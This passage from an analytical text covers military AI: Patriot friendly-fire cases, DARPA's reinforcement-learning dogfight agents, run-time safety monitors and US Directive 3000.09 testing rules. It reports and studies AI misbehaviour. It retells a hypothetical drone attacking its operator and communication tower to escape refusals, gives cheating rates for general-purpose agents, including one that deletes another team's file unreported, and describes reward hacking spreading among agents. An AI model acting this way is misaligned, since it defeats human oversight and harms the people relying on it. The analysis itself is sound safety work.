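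Yet Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed. Trusting the computer too little can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Its Aegis system showed the airliner climbing, but the captain was told that it was descending, and nobody senior checked the display. Some analysts class this as a case of too little trust in the machine, though *Meaning-less Human Control* puts more weight on the difficulty of working with such a complex system under pressure. A general instruction to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner.

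The problem has persisted beyond the equipment of 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, without killing anyone, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

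### What the inquiries changed

The British board made twelve recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and operations staff. The commander who reviewed the findings added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The criteria that the board had called too broad were in American software, and the only published recommendations on these were that the Americans should get the full report and that British liaison officers should follow up.

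The Defense Science Board's task force judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that a proper fix had never attracted enough support. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and better exchange of data between air defence systems.

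After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Approval takes time, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for it, so the order in effect took the Patriots out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held firing authority in 2017, when Hawley was writing. By then the Army taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but it had not lengthened their training much. Similar errors still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events did not follow the script.

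Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because it judged people in hindsight for doing what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004 Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Lawyers might see a responsibility gap here, though the 1992 paper makes it hard to argue that nobody foresaw the danger.

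### Reading the rule afterwards

The British board was able to identify the rule that caused the error. It found that the Tornado's descent matched the criteria in the computer, and it proposed narrower ones. Engineers had also been able to find the cause of an earlier Patriot failure. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces that failure, in which the system did not track incoming missiles, to a computer that lost precision when it ran too long without a restart. Specialists already understood the fault and had written a patch, but had not treated it as urgent.

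Because the rule was readable, investigators knew which criteria the computer had applied. However, the Defense Science Board's task force wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and the Tornado's power failure remained only the most likely explanation.

A planning system such as the invented radar drone would be nearly as easy to examine, if it kept records. Investigators would find the formula, the map and the scores of the three routes, and could notice that the clinic was missing. A trained policy is harder to examine because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that training has adjusted together, none of which is a criterion that investigators could read and judge too broad.

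Investigators could still learn a good deal by experiment. Suppose a learned classifier had replaced the Patriot's criteria and had rated the Tornado 93 percent likely to be an anti-radiation missile. With the recorded radar data and an exact copy of the software, investigators could replay the last minute and get the same 93 percent. They could then add an IFF reply, which might lower the figure to 2 percent, or make the descent shallower, which might lower it to 40. After thousands of simulated landings, they would have a fair idea of which friendly aircraft were in danger. Investigators can't replay a human crew's decisions in this way, so the classifier might be easier to investigate than the crew that relied on it.

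This depends on having the right records. A system that keeps learning in the field would have to save a copy of itself at each launch. If nobody includes radar interference in the simulation, no simulated flight will produce the false track that led to White's death. Repairing a learned classifier would also be less predictable than changing a written criterion. The Army could narrow the criterion and work out in advance which aircraft the change would spare. Retraining the classifier on more landing jets might change how it responds to real missiles, so the Army would have to repeat its tests.

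Recording equipment has to be ordered before the weapon enters service. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, similarly argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems, and that certification should reveal them before the military awards a contract. Such a review would work only if the reviewers checked the design against the place where troops will use it. The Patriot's criteria could also be read before the war, yet the batteries went to Iraq with settings for anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

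## Air combat agents trained by trial and error

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see why they were too broad, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such criteria. Engineers write a scoring formula and a simulator, and the agent learns a policy for flying the aircraft through a very large number of practice fights. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, tried this on close air combat, first in a simulated tournament in August 2020 and then in a real fighter aircraft from December 2022. One competitor published its scoring formulas, so readers can trace a surprising tactic back to the score that produced it.

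### How an agent learns to dogfight

A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to point their aircraft's gun at the other aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin trained an agent to dogfight.

The simulator models two F-16s. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and sets four controls: ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. It has no trigger. Instead, a narrow cone extends from each aircraft's nose, and an aircraft takes damage while it is inside the other's cone at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet:

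damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

Damage is one point per second at 500 feet and half a point per second at 1,750 feet. An aircraft loses when its health reaches zero or when it drops below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft has lost after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

A score based only on damage would give an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, because it almost never gets its opponent into the cone. So the engineers also gave points for intermediate steps, such as closing in from behind, and took points away for flying too low. This technique, called reward shaping, let them build fighter pilots' knowledge into the score. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the trained policies, and the engineers adjusted the scoring formulas until they liked the result.

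During training, the agent flies while software records what it senses, what it does and what rewards it receives. The software then adjusts the agent's numerical settings to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats. The formula includes a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent from settling on the first thing that works. Lockheed trained three policies this way, one for getting behind the opponent and two for shooting. A fourth policy, the selector, chooses among them ten times per second.

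Lockheed's agent first trained against easy opponents that followed scripts. Once it was winning often enough, the engineers added harder ones, including its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents. Training an agent against copies of itself is called self-play, and training it against a changing pool of opponents is called league training. The pool eventually held thirty opponents besides the agent itself, and the software chose the difficult ones more often. Each of the three basic policies took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

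Before the final, the engineers ran 300 test fights, pitting the version they would submit against the agent's first version and against each of its two shooting policies flying alone. The submitted version won 191 fights, drew 52 and lost 57, including some to its own shooting policies.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA held the trials to build trust in autonomous air combat before risking an aircraft. Eight teams took part in the three-day final event. On the first day, their agents flew against opponents built by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which had also built the simulator. On the second day, every team fought every other team. The best four went into a knockout round on the third day and then had the chance to fight a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course for F-16 pilots.

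Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed in the final. Heron's agent then won all five fights against an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5-0.

The setting was strange for the human pilot, who had a chair, replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. This spared the pilot the physical strain of hard turns, but it also took away the feel of the aircraft and the ordinary view from a cockpit. The agent got exact numbers for everything that mattered. Five fights are too few to show how often the agent would beat pilots in general, but luck is unlikely to explain two different agents winning all five.

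### Head-on attacks

The most discussed behaviour was Heron's opening move. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally require human pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid them to face each other directly.

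Lockheed's agent also attacked head-on, and its formulas show why. The policy for getting behind the opponent had a term for relative position. The shooting policies instead had a simpler term that deducted points for pointing the nose away from the opponent. The table shows both terms applied to four positions.

| Position of the agent | Score for the positioning policy | Score for the shooting policies |
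|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on it | +1 | 0 |
| Beside the opponent, nose on it | 0 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, nose on it (head-on) | −1 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, nose pointing away | −1 | −1 |

The positioning policy lost as many points for a head-on approach as for having an enemy on its tail, which is roughly how pilots are taught to think. The shooting policies earned as many points for attacking from the front as from behind, except that they lost points when the opponent aimed at them. The selector, which decided when to use which policy, was scored in a similar way. Its designers wanted the scoring to resemble the contest's damage calculation, which depends on distance and where the attacker's nose points, but not on the side of the attack or the risk of collision.

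Earlier versions of the selector lost points whenever they were not behind the opponent. Lockheed removed this penalty in the seventh version, and the surplus of wins over losses in 300 test fights rose from 95 to 111. That version also had an extra shooting policy to choose from, so the improvement may not have come from removing the penalty.

This evidence all concerns Lockheed's agent, and Heron may have written a different formula. But both agents fought under the same rules, and both learned that attacking from the front was advantageous.

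Whether the agent's tactic was a better solution or a product of the simulator depends on the objection. The training rule is a weak objection because it exists to keep pilots alive in practice, and an enemy will not observe it. An air force may reasonably accept more risk of collision with an uncrewed aircraft than with a crewed one. If the commander wants to take that risk, the agent found a usable tactic that human pilots had good reason not to practise.

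A stronger objection is that the agents had perfect information. Two aircraft flying at each other at 700 feet per second each cross the whole damage zone in less than two seconds, during which the agent makes about 90 adjustments. The cone is two degrees wide, so it is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet but only 17 feet across at 500 feet, where it does the most damage. A sensor reading that arrived a tenth of a second late would misplace the other aircraft by 140 feet along the line of approach, and a sideways error of 10 feet would be enough to miss at the closest range. The simulator added no sensor noise, so the agents never had to allow for such errors.

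The cone also replaced the gun. Ben Bell of Heron told Aviation Week that data on when to pull the trigger is "really sparse", and the contest avoided this problem by letting agents score without firing. A real pilot has a limited number of rounds, and each burst takes time to reach the target, so pointing the aircraft at an opponent is not enough to score.

DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel "Animal" Javorsek, warned that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and that simulation is "doomed to succeed" (The Next Web, 2020). However, the same report describes a fight that Heron's agent would not have won if it only knew how to exploit head-on passes. The agent could not get its gun low enough to shoot, but seconds later it was back on Banger's tail and won from just inside 3,000 feet.

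The agents had most likely learned real skill at manoeuvring and used it in a game that rewarded head-on attacks too heavily. Engineers could test this by adding noise, delay and a realistic gun to the simulator and flying the same agents again. If the head-on attack still won, it would deserve a place in the tactics manual; otherwise, the 5-0 result would be weaker evidence about air combat than it seemed.

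### The X-62A flights

In early December 2022, trained agents controlled a real fighter on several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had loaded the agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight control software at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The programme had started work on simulated fights less than three years earlier.

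By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The number of lines is hard to interpret because some changes are trivial, but it shows that the team did not simply copy an agent from the simulator into the jet. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly agents after training to measure the difference between simulated and live flight.

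Even the type of computer an agent runs on can affect whether it wins. Pope and colleagues found that an identical network with identical inputs gave outputs that differed at about the sixth decimal place on a different model of graphics chip. The agent made fifty decisions per second, and these differences compounded until it lost some fights it would otherwise have won. To address this, Lockheed cut off the extra decimals during training. An accident investigator who replays a recorded engagement therefore needs the same chip as well as the same software, or the replay may end differently.

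The live dogfights took place in September 2023, against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the team began with defensive manoeuvres to build up safety. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, and DARPA told FlightGlobal that they never had to intervene in the dogfights.

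The aircraft, flying at 1,200 miles per hour, came no closer than 2,000 feet to each other, twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes in 2020. This distance was sensible because there were people in both aircraft, but it meant that the flights could not show whether the near-collision tactic works outside a simulator. They did show that trained agents can fly a full-size fighter against a live opponent within tight limits, which was what DARPA had set out to establish. The test team had planned for every situation the agents faced.

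In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while agents responded to a simulated threat. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot in the back seat touched the controls. Later work went beyond dogfights. Bolt Flight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes Have Remy, a project in which Lockheed flew agents that try to evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School helped define the threats, examine the agents' decisions and interpret the flight data. This work gives the people who will judge such agents some experience of how the agents go wrong, although people had again defined the threats beforehand.

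### Run-time assurance

An agent that changes every night is very hard to certify by conventional methods, because yesterday's safe flight was made by different software. Run-time assurance avoids having to certify the agent. Engineers add a simpler, trusted monitor that switches to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave set limits. They have to verify only the monitor, the limits and the backup controller, none of which changes overnight.

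For example, a fighter that must stay above 1,000 feet might be diving at 400 feet per second and need 1,200 feet of height to pull out. The monitor keeps calculating what would happen if the backup controller took over now. If the backup took over at 2,200 feet, the aircraft would level off exactly at the limit, so the monitor has to act earlier, say at 2,400 feet. If the takeover came at 1,800 feet, the aircraft would level off at 600 feet, 400 feet below the limit.

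In Lockheed's simulated fights, a penalty in the score did not reliably keep the agent above the minimum altitude. The scoring formula deducted up to four points for flying too low, and an agent that broke the altitude limit lost the match. The version Lockheed submitted never broke the limit in 300 test fights, but an earlier version with the same penalty did so seven times.

The X-62A has a related device, which the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system. An official there said it let the team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness problems. The safety pilots did a similar job. They reacted more slowly, but they could also object to things for which nobody had set a limit.

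These limits work best for things an aircraft can measure, such as height, speed and the distance to another aircraft. A monitor on the hypothetical radar drone could stop it from hitting the ground and keep it inside its assigned area, but could not keep it away from a clinic that is missing from the map. The limits must be narrow enough to protect people, but wide enough to let the aircraft fight without the monitor repeatedly interrupting safe manoeuvres.

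### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that attacked its own side. In his account, as PolitiFact summarises it, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and an operator gave the final go-ahead. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so it attacked the operator when refused permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

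The story spread widely as a report of a real test. The Air Force told The War Zone that it had run no such simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, said in a correction on 2 June that Hamilton "misspoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, based on plausible scenarios.

The account therefore provides no evidence of what drones do, but it has some value as an argument about scoring. Suppose a drone earns 100 points for each site it attacks, and the operator refuses four attacks in ten. A drone that obeys averages 60 points per site, while one whose attacks nobody can refuse averages 100. A penalty for harming the operator removes only one way of closing that gap. Osei's cleaning robot had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

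But the scenario depends on several assumptions that Hamilton's listeners may not have noticed. The drone must have a model in which operators and towers affect its score, and it must have tried such attacks in training, so somebody must have built a simulator that allowed them. Lockheed's dogfighting agent could not have learned such attacks because its simulation contained only two aircraft and no operator.

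The approval step is also odd. The drone supposedly needed approval to attack a missile site, yet it attacked a person and a tower without it. That is possible only if the refusal was a message to the software rather than a lock on the weapon. If the weapon stayed locked until an operator approved the attack, the drone would gain nothing by cutting the link. However, the lock would make the drone useless under enemy jamming, and a force that wants it to keep fighting there has to decide what it may do without contact with its operator.

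### Cheating by general-purpose agents

Better evidence on specification gaming now comes from AI agents that do office and programming work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest, 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

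Faisal describes one of the cases, in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The space was free, so the agent had met the written goal.

The spread between models suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them. Among Google's models, the cheating rate was 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If tasks are independent, even a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of them has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

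The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took shortcuts or did things the rules prohibited, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of cases.

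Agents that work together can also learn cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest. The Department of Defense wanted autonomous machines to pass lessons to one another, and Vaid's results are a reason to check those lessons before they are shared.

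### Why varied training may not cure it

The usual remedy for an agent that exploits one simulator is to train it in many. Pope and colleagues planned to vary the simulated aircraft and give the agent incomplete information. In general-purpose models, this remedy may encourage reward-seeking, which means working out what the scorer will reward and doing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, as reward-seeking does.

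Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, a habit suited to that kind can help on all of them. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, a habit suited to one kind can help on only 100 tasks, while working out what the scorer rewards can help on all 10,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

The experimental evidence that this kind of training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This makes reward-seeking look less like an inevitable result of the training, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original finding.

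The prediction matters little for a weapon controller like Lockheed's, which receives positions and speeds and sets four controls. The agent has no description of its scorer and cannot reason about one, and varying the wind or the sensors would not change that. Its specification gaming happens in training, when the simulator rewards behaviour that would not help in real combat. This is harder for a reviewer to spot than the deleted file, because the result can look like excellent flying.

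The results on general-purpose agents carry over much more directly to military systems that take orders in words, plan with a language model or divide work among several such agents. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the warning that cheating on minor tasks is a bad sign for important ones. That suspicion is reasonable, but the cheating rates do not transfer, because Gray Swan measured them on ordinary tasks. A model with a rate of 0.8 percent there could cheat more or less often when it plans an attack. Anyone who wants to use it for planning attacks would have to measure its rate on that task, with scenarios the developers have not seen.

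## US Directive 3000.09 and the problem of testing for the unforeseen

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The Department of Defense issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, when no other country had published anything comparable. It contains guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful, especially those that could lead to unintended engagements. The department's list of possible causes of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", alongside jamming, decoys and software errors. Only a year earlier, the department had described unforeseen situations in its roadmap as ones in which an autonomous system may find the optimal solution.

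The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that list. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the policy had not changed, and that the department was responding to changes in technology, its own organisation and the security environment. The update came when it did because the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

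### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. The right-hand column applies its categories to the invented radar drone.

| Category | Wording in the directive | The radar drone in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | engages only targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator" | An operator picks one radar, and the drone flies there and destroys it. |
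| Autonomous | can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | The drone searches an area and attacks any enemy radar it finds. |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | an autonomous weapon whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" | The drone does the same, but an operator watches and can call off an attack. |

In 2023 the department added a definition of "specific target group", a term that had caused a lot of confusion in the 2012 version. The definition covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. Without it, a developer could have argued that a drone that hunts for a certain model of tank was semi-autonomous because an operator had selected the model.

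The categories do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen, gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that is an autonomous weapon even though it uses only traditional software. It circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radio signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks when it finds a match.

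The radar drone that chose route C, by contrast, is semi-autonomous if an operator selected the radar as its target. A semi-autonomous weapon may even rank the targets its operator has selected and decide when to fire at them.

People still argue about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon to update them but keep their basic approach. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* claims that the department changed the definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023 by deleting "human" before "operator". This claim is hard to maintain because the glossary defines an operator as "a person".

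### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level may differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but may make all of these decisions before launch.

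Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrates the role of human judgment with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. When more missiles approach than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it picks its own targets. Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, counts two human judgments: a commander authorised the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switched the mode. The same reasoning applies to a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with image-recognition software and that nobody can recall after launch.

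The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each target, though many people, including senior officers, believe it does. In a commentary for CSIS, Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones and said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people. Allen calls Pelini "simply wrong" and notes that the policy exempted the kind of defence Pelini was working on from its extra review. The Pentagon does require a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but that rule comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

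The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. Horowitz adds that it doesn't restrict research, prototypes or experiments. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review, but that is true of every weapon. Horowitz thinks false beliefs about the directive are harmful because officials hold back from useful weapons for fear of rules that do not exist.

However, a commander's judgment before launch can become outdated if the situation changes afterwards. Suppose a commander sends the radar drone to search a valley at six in the morning, after checking that nobody lives there. At nine, refugees set up camp beside one of the radars. The commander's decision was careful and well informed, but the valley is no longer empty. Such changes are much more likely during a drone's nine-hour search than during a missile's 30-second flight.

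### The design and test requirements

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", but testers cannot apply this standard to a situation nobody anticipated. In 2023 the Department of Defense added that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". This makes the testers' task manageable, but they have to guess which countermeasures an enemy will find practicable, and a losing enemy may try unusual ones.

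The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area.

These limits are the directive's most useful protection against surprises, because the weapon can stay within them without interpreting its surroundings. If the commander had given the drone two hours in the valley, it would have left at eight, before the refugees came. The limits would not protect the clinic under route C, which lies inside the permitted area. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a rule against firing near unmapped buildings could be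 one. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the drone cannot get further input, so it can only break off.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The Department of Defense explained in 2023 that this means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The department did not want to require the lowest possible risk, because that would mean a weapon that never fired.

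In 2012, the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements. Since 2023, it has required them to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work.

The 2023 version of the directive added a requirement that technology be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Patriot's written criteria would probably have met this requirement more easily than a trained policy would, but the directive sets no standard for how much explanation is enough.

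Directive 3000.09 requires the test programme to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", as it did in 2012. Emergent behaviour arises when parts of a system interact with each other or with their surroundings in ways that nobody programmed. Testers cannot list it beforehand, but they can run the weapon in varied and complicated conditions, look for anything odd and try to find its cause.

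Before the weapon is fielded, engineers must also show the department that they can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour discovered during operations. This is a sensible precaution, and by requiring it the department acknowledges that testing will miss some faults. If such a fault causes an accident, reprogramming can only prevent later accidents of the same kind.

### Testing again after a change

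After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any further change requires new testing to check that its safety features still work. Testers look in particular for new "operating states" and for changes in the state transition matrix, a table that records how the system can move between states. A simple drone might have five states (standby, search, track, attack and return), so its table would have 25 entries. If a software update lets the drone go from search to attack without tracking the target first, one entry changes and the testers can see it.

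If engineers retrained the drone's image-recognition software on new pictures, all 25 entries in the table could stay the same even if the drone began mistaking ambulances for missile launchers. The testers would therefore have to repeat the recognition tests too. The 2023 version of the directive asks them to identify "other relevant changes", which is broad enough to cover retraining.

The Congressional Research Service writes that a system changed by machine learning would have to be tested again. This is a reasonable interpretation, although the directive's retesting rules do not mention machine learning. Retesting is difficult to combine with learning in the field, which the Pentagon hoped for in 2011. A drone that learns during a mission may change its policy hundreds of times before it lands. If every update counts as a change, the drone must wait for testers after each one, which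 defeats the purpose of learning during the mission. Testers could instead approve the learning process as a whole, but they would then be accepting behaviour they have not seen.

For software that engineers retrain on the ground, Allen had recommended that reviewers approve how the engineers produce training data and test new versions, and list the new features that would require another review. In 2023 the department instead adopted a more general rule. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. People could disagree about whether one night's retraining changes a weapon that much.

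### Senior review and the ways around it

Some autonomous weapons must pass the senior review twice, in addition to the normal checks for new weapons. Before formal development, they need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering. Before fielding, they need approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. These officials verify, among other things, that the weapon has limits in time and area, that its design takes account of "risks to non-targets", and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

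Many weapons are exempt, and in 2023 the department widened the exemptions.

| Weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | exempt | exempt |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles | exempt if they are at the base or on the vehicle | exempt even if they are elsewhere on the network |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects | review required | exempt |
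| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | exempt | exempt |

The third exemption could be very wide. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it encounters a formation of enemy tanks, it may fight them without a prior senior review as long as it does not target people, though tanks usually have people inside. Scharre points out that weapons defending a base or a crewed ship are exempt only when they respond to sudden or massive attacks, a condition the department left out for uncrewed vehicles.

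The Patriot falls under the second exemption, so the kind of weapon that killed three friendly aircrew in 2003 would not need a senior review today. Long experience with such systems is one reason for the exemption, and the design and test requirements still apply to them. But under the 2023 wording, a battery may also fire in automatic mode when nobody is on site and the network is down, leaving no one to switch it off by hand.

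The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one reviewing official can. The 2012 version also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review, which the 2023 version omits. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, separately requires legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the general testing requirements either. The defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

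It is hard to tell how well the review works, because the Pentagon does not discuss it. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the 2023 reissue, officials refused to comment on particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes one official as saying in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and reports that the official said the details were classified.

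### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to look for the failure rate at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5 percent, and to treat anything higher as implausible. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

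p = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials have not shown that it is.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the trials still allow |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Showing that a system fails one-tenth as often takes ten times as many trials. In 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one trial, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a failure to show that a new system does better. The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Even if none of them had involved a failure, that record would still be consistent with a failure rate of 13 percent.

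The trials must also be independent, and field trials often are not. If a team flies 30 trials a day for ten days, each day's trials share the weather, the sensor settings and perhaps a tired crew. In the worst case, the 300 flights count as only ten trials, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 26 percent.

The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tested ones. The final version of Lockheed's dogfighting agent never went below the minimum altitude in 300 test fights, so its rate of doing so was probably below 1 percent in fights of that kind. Its opponents in those fights were its first version and two of its own shooting policies. The tests set no limit on the rate against a human pilot who deliberately lured it towards the ground.

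Unforeseen situations can easily dominate the total risk. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 trials, and 98 percent of its missions will resemble them. In the other 2 percent it will meet something that nobody tested, where the failure rate could be as high as 100 percent. The upper bound for all missions is then

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% = about 2.1%

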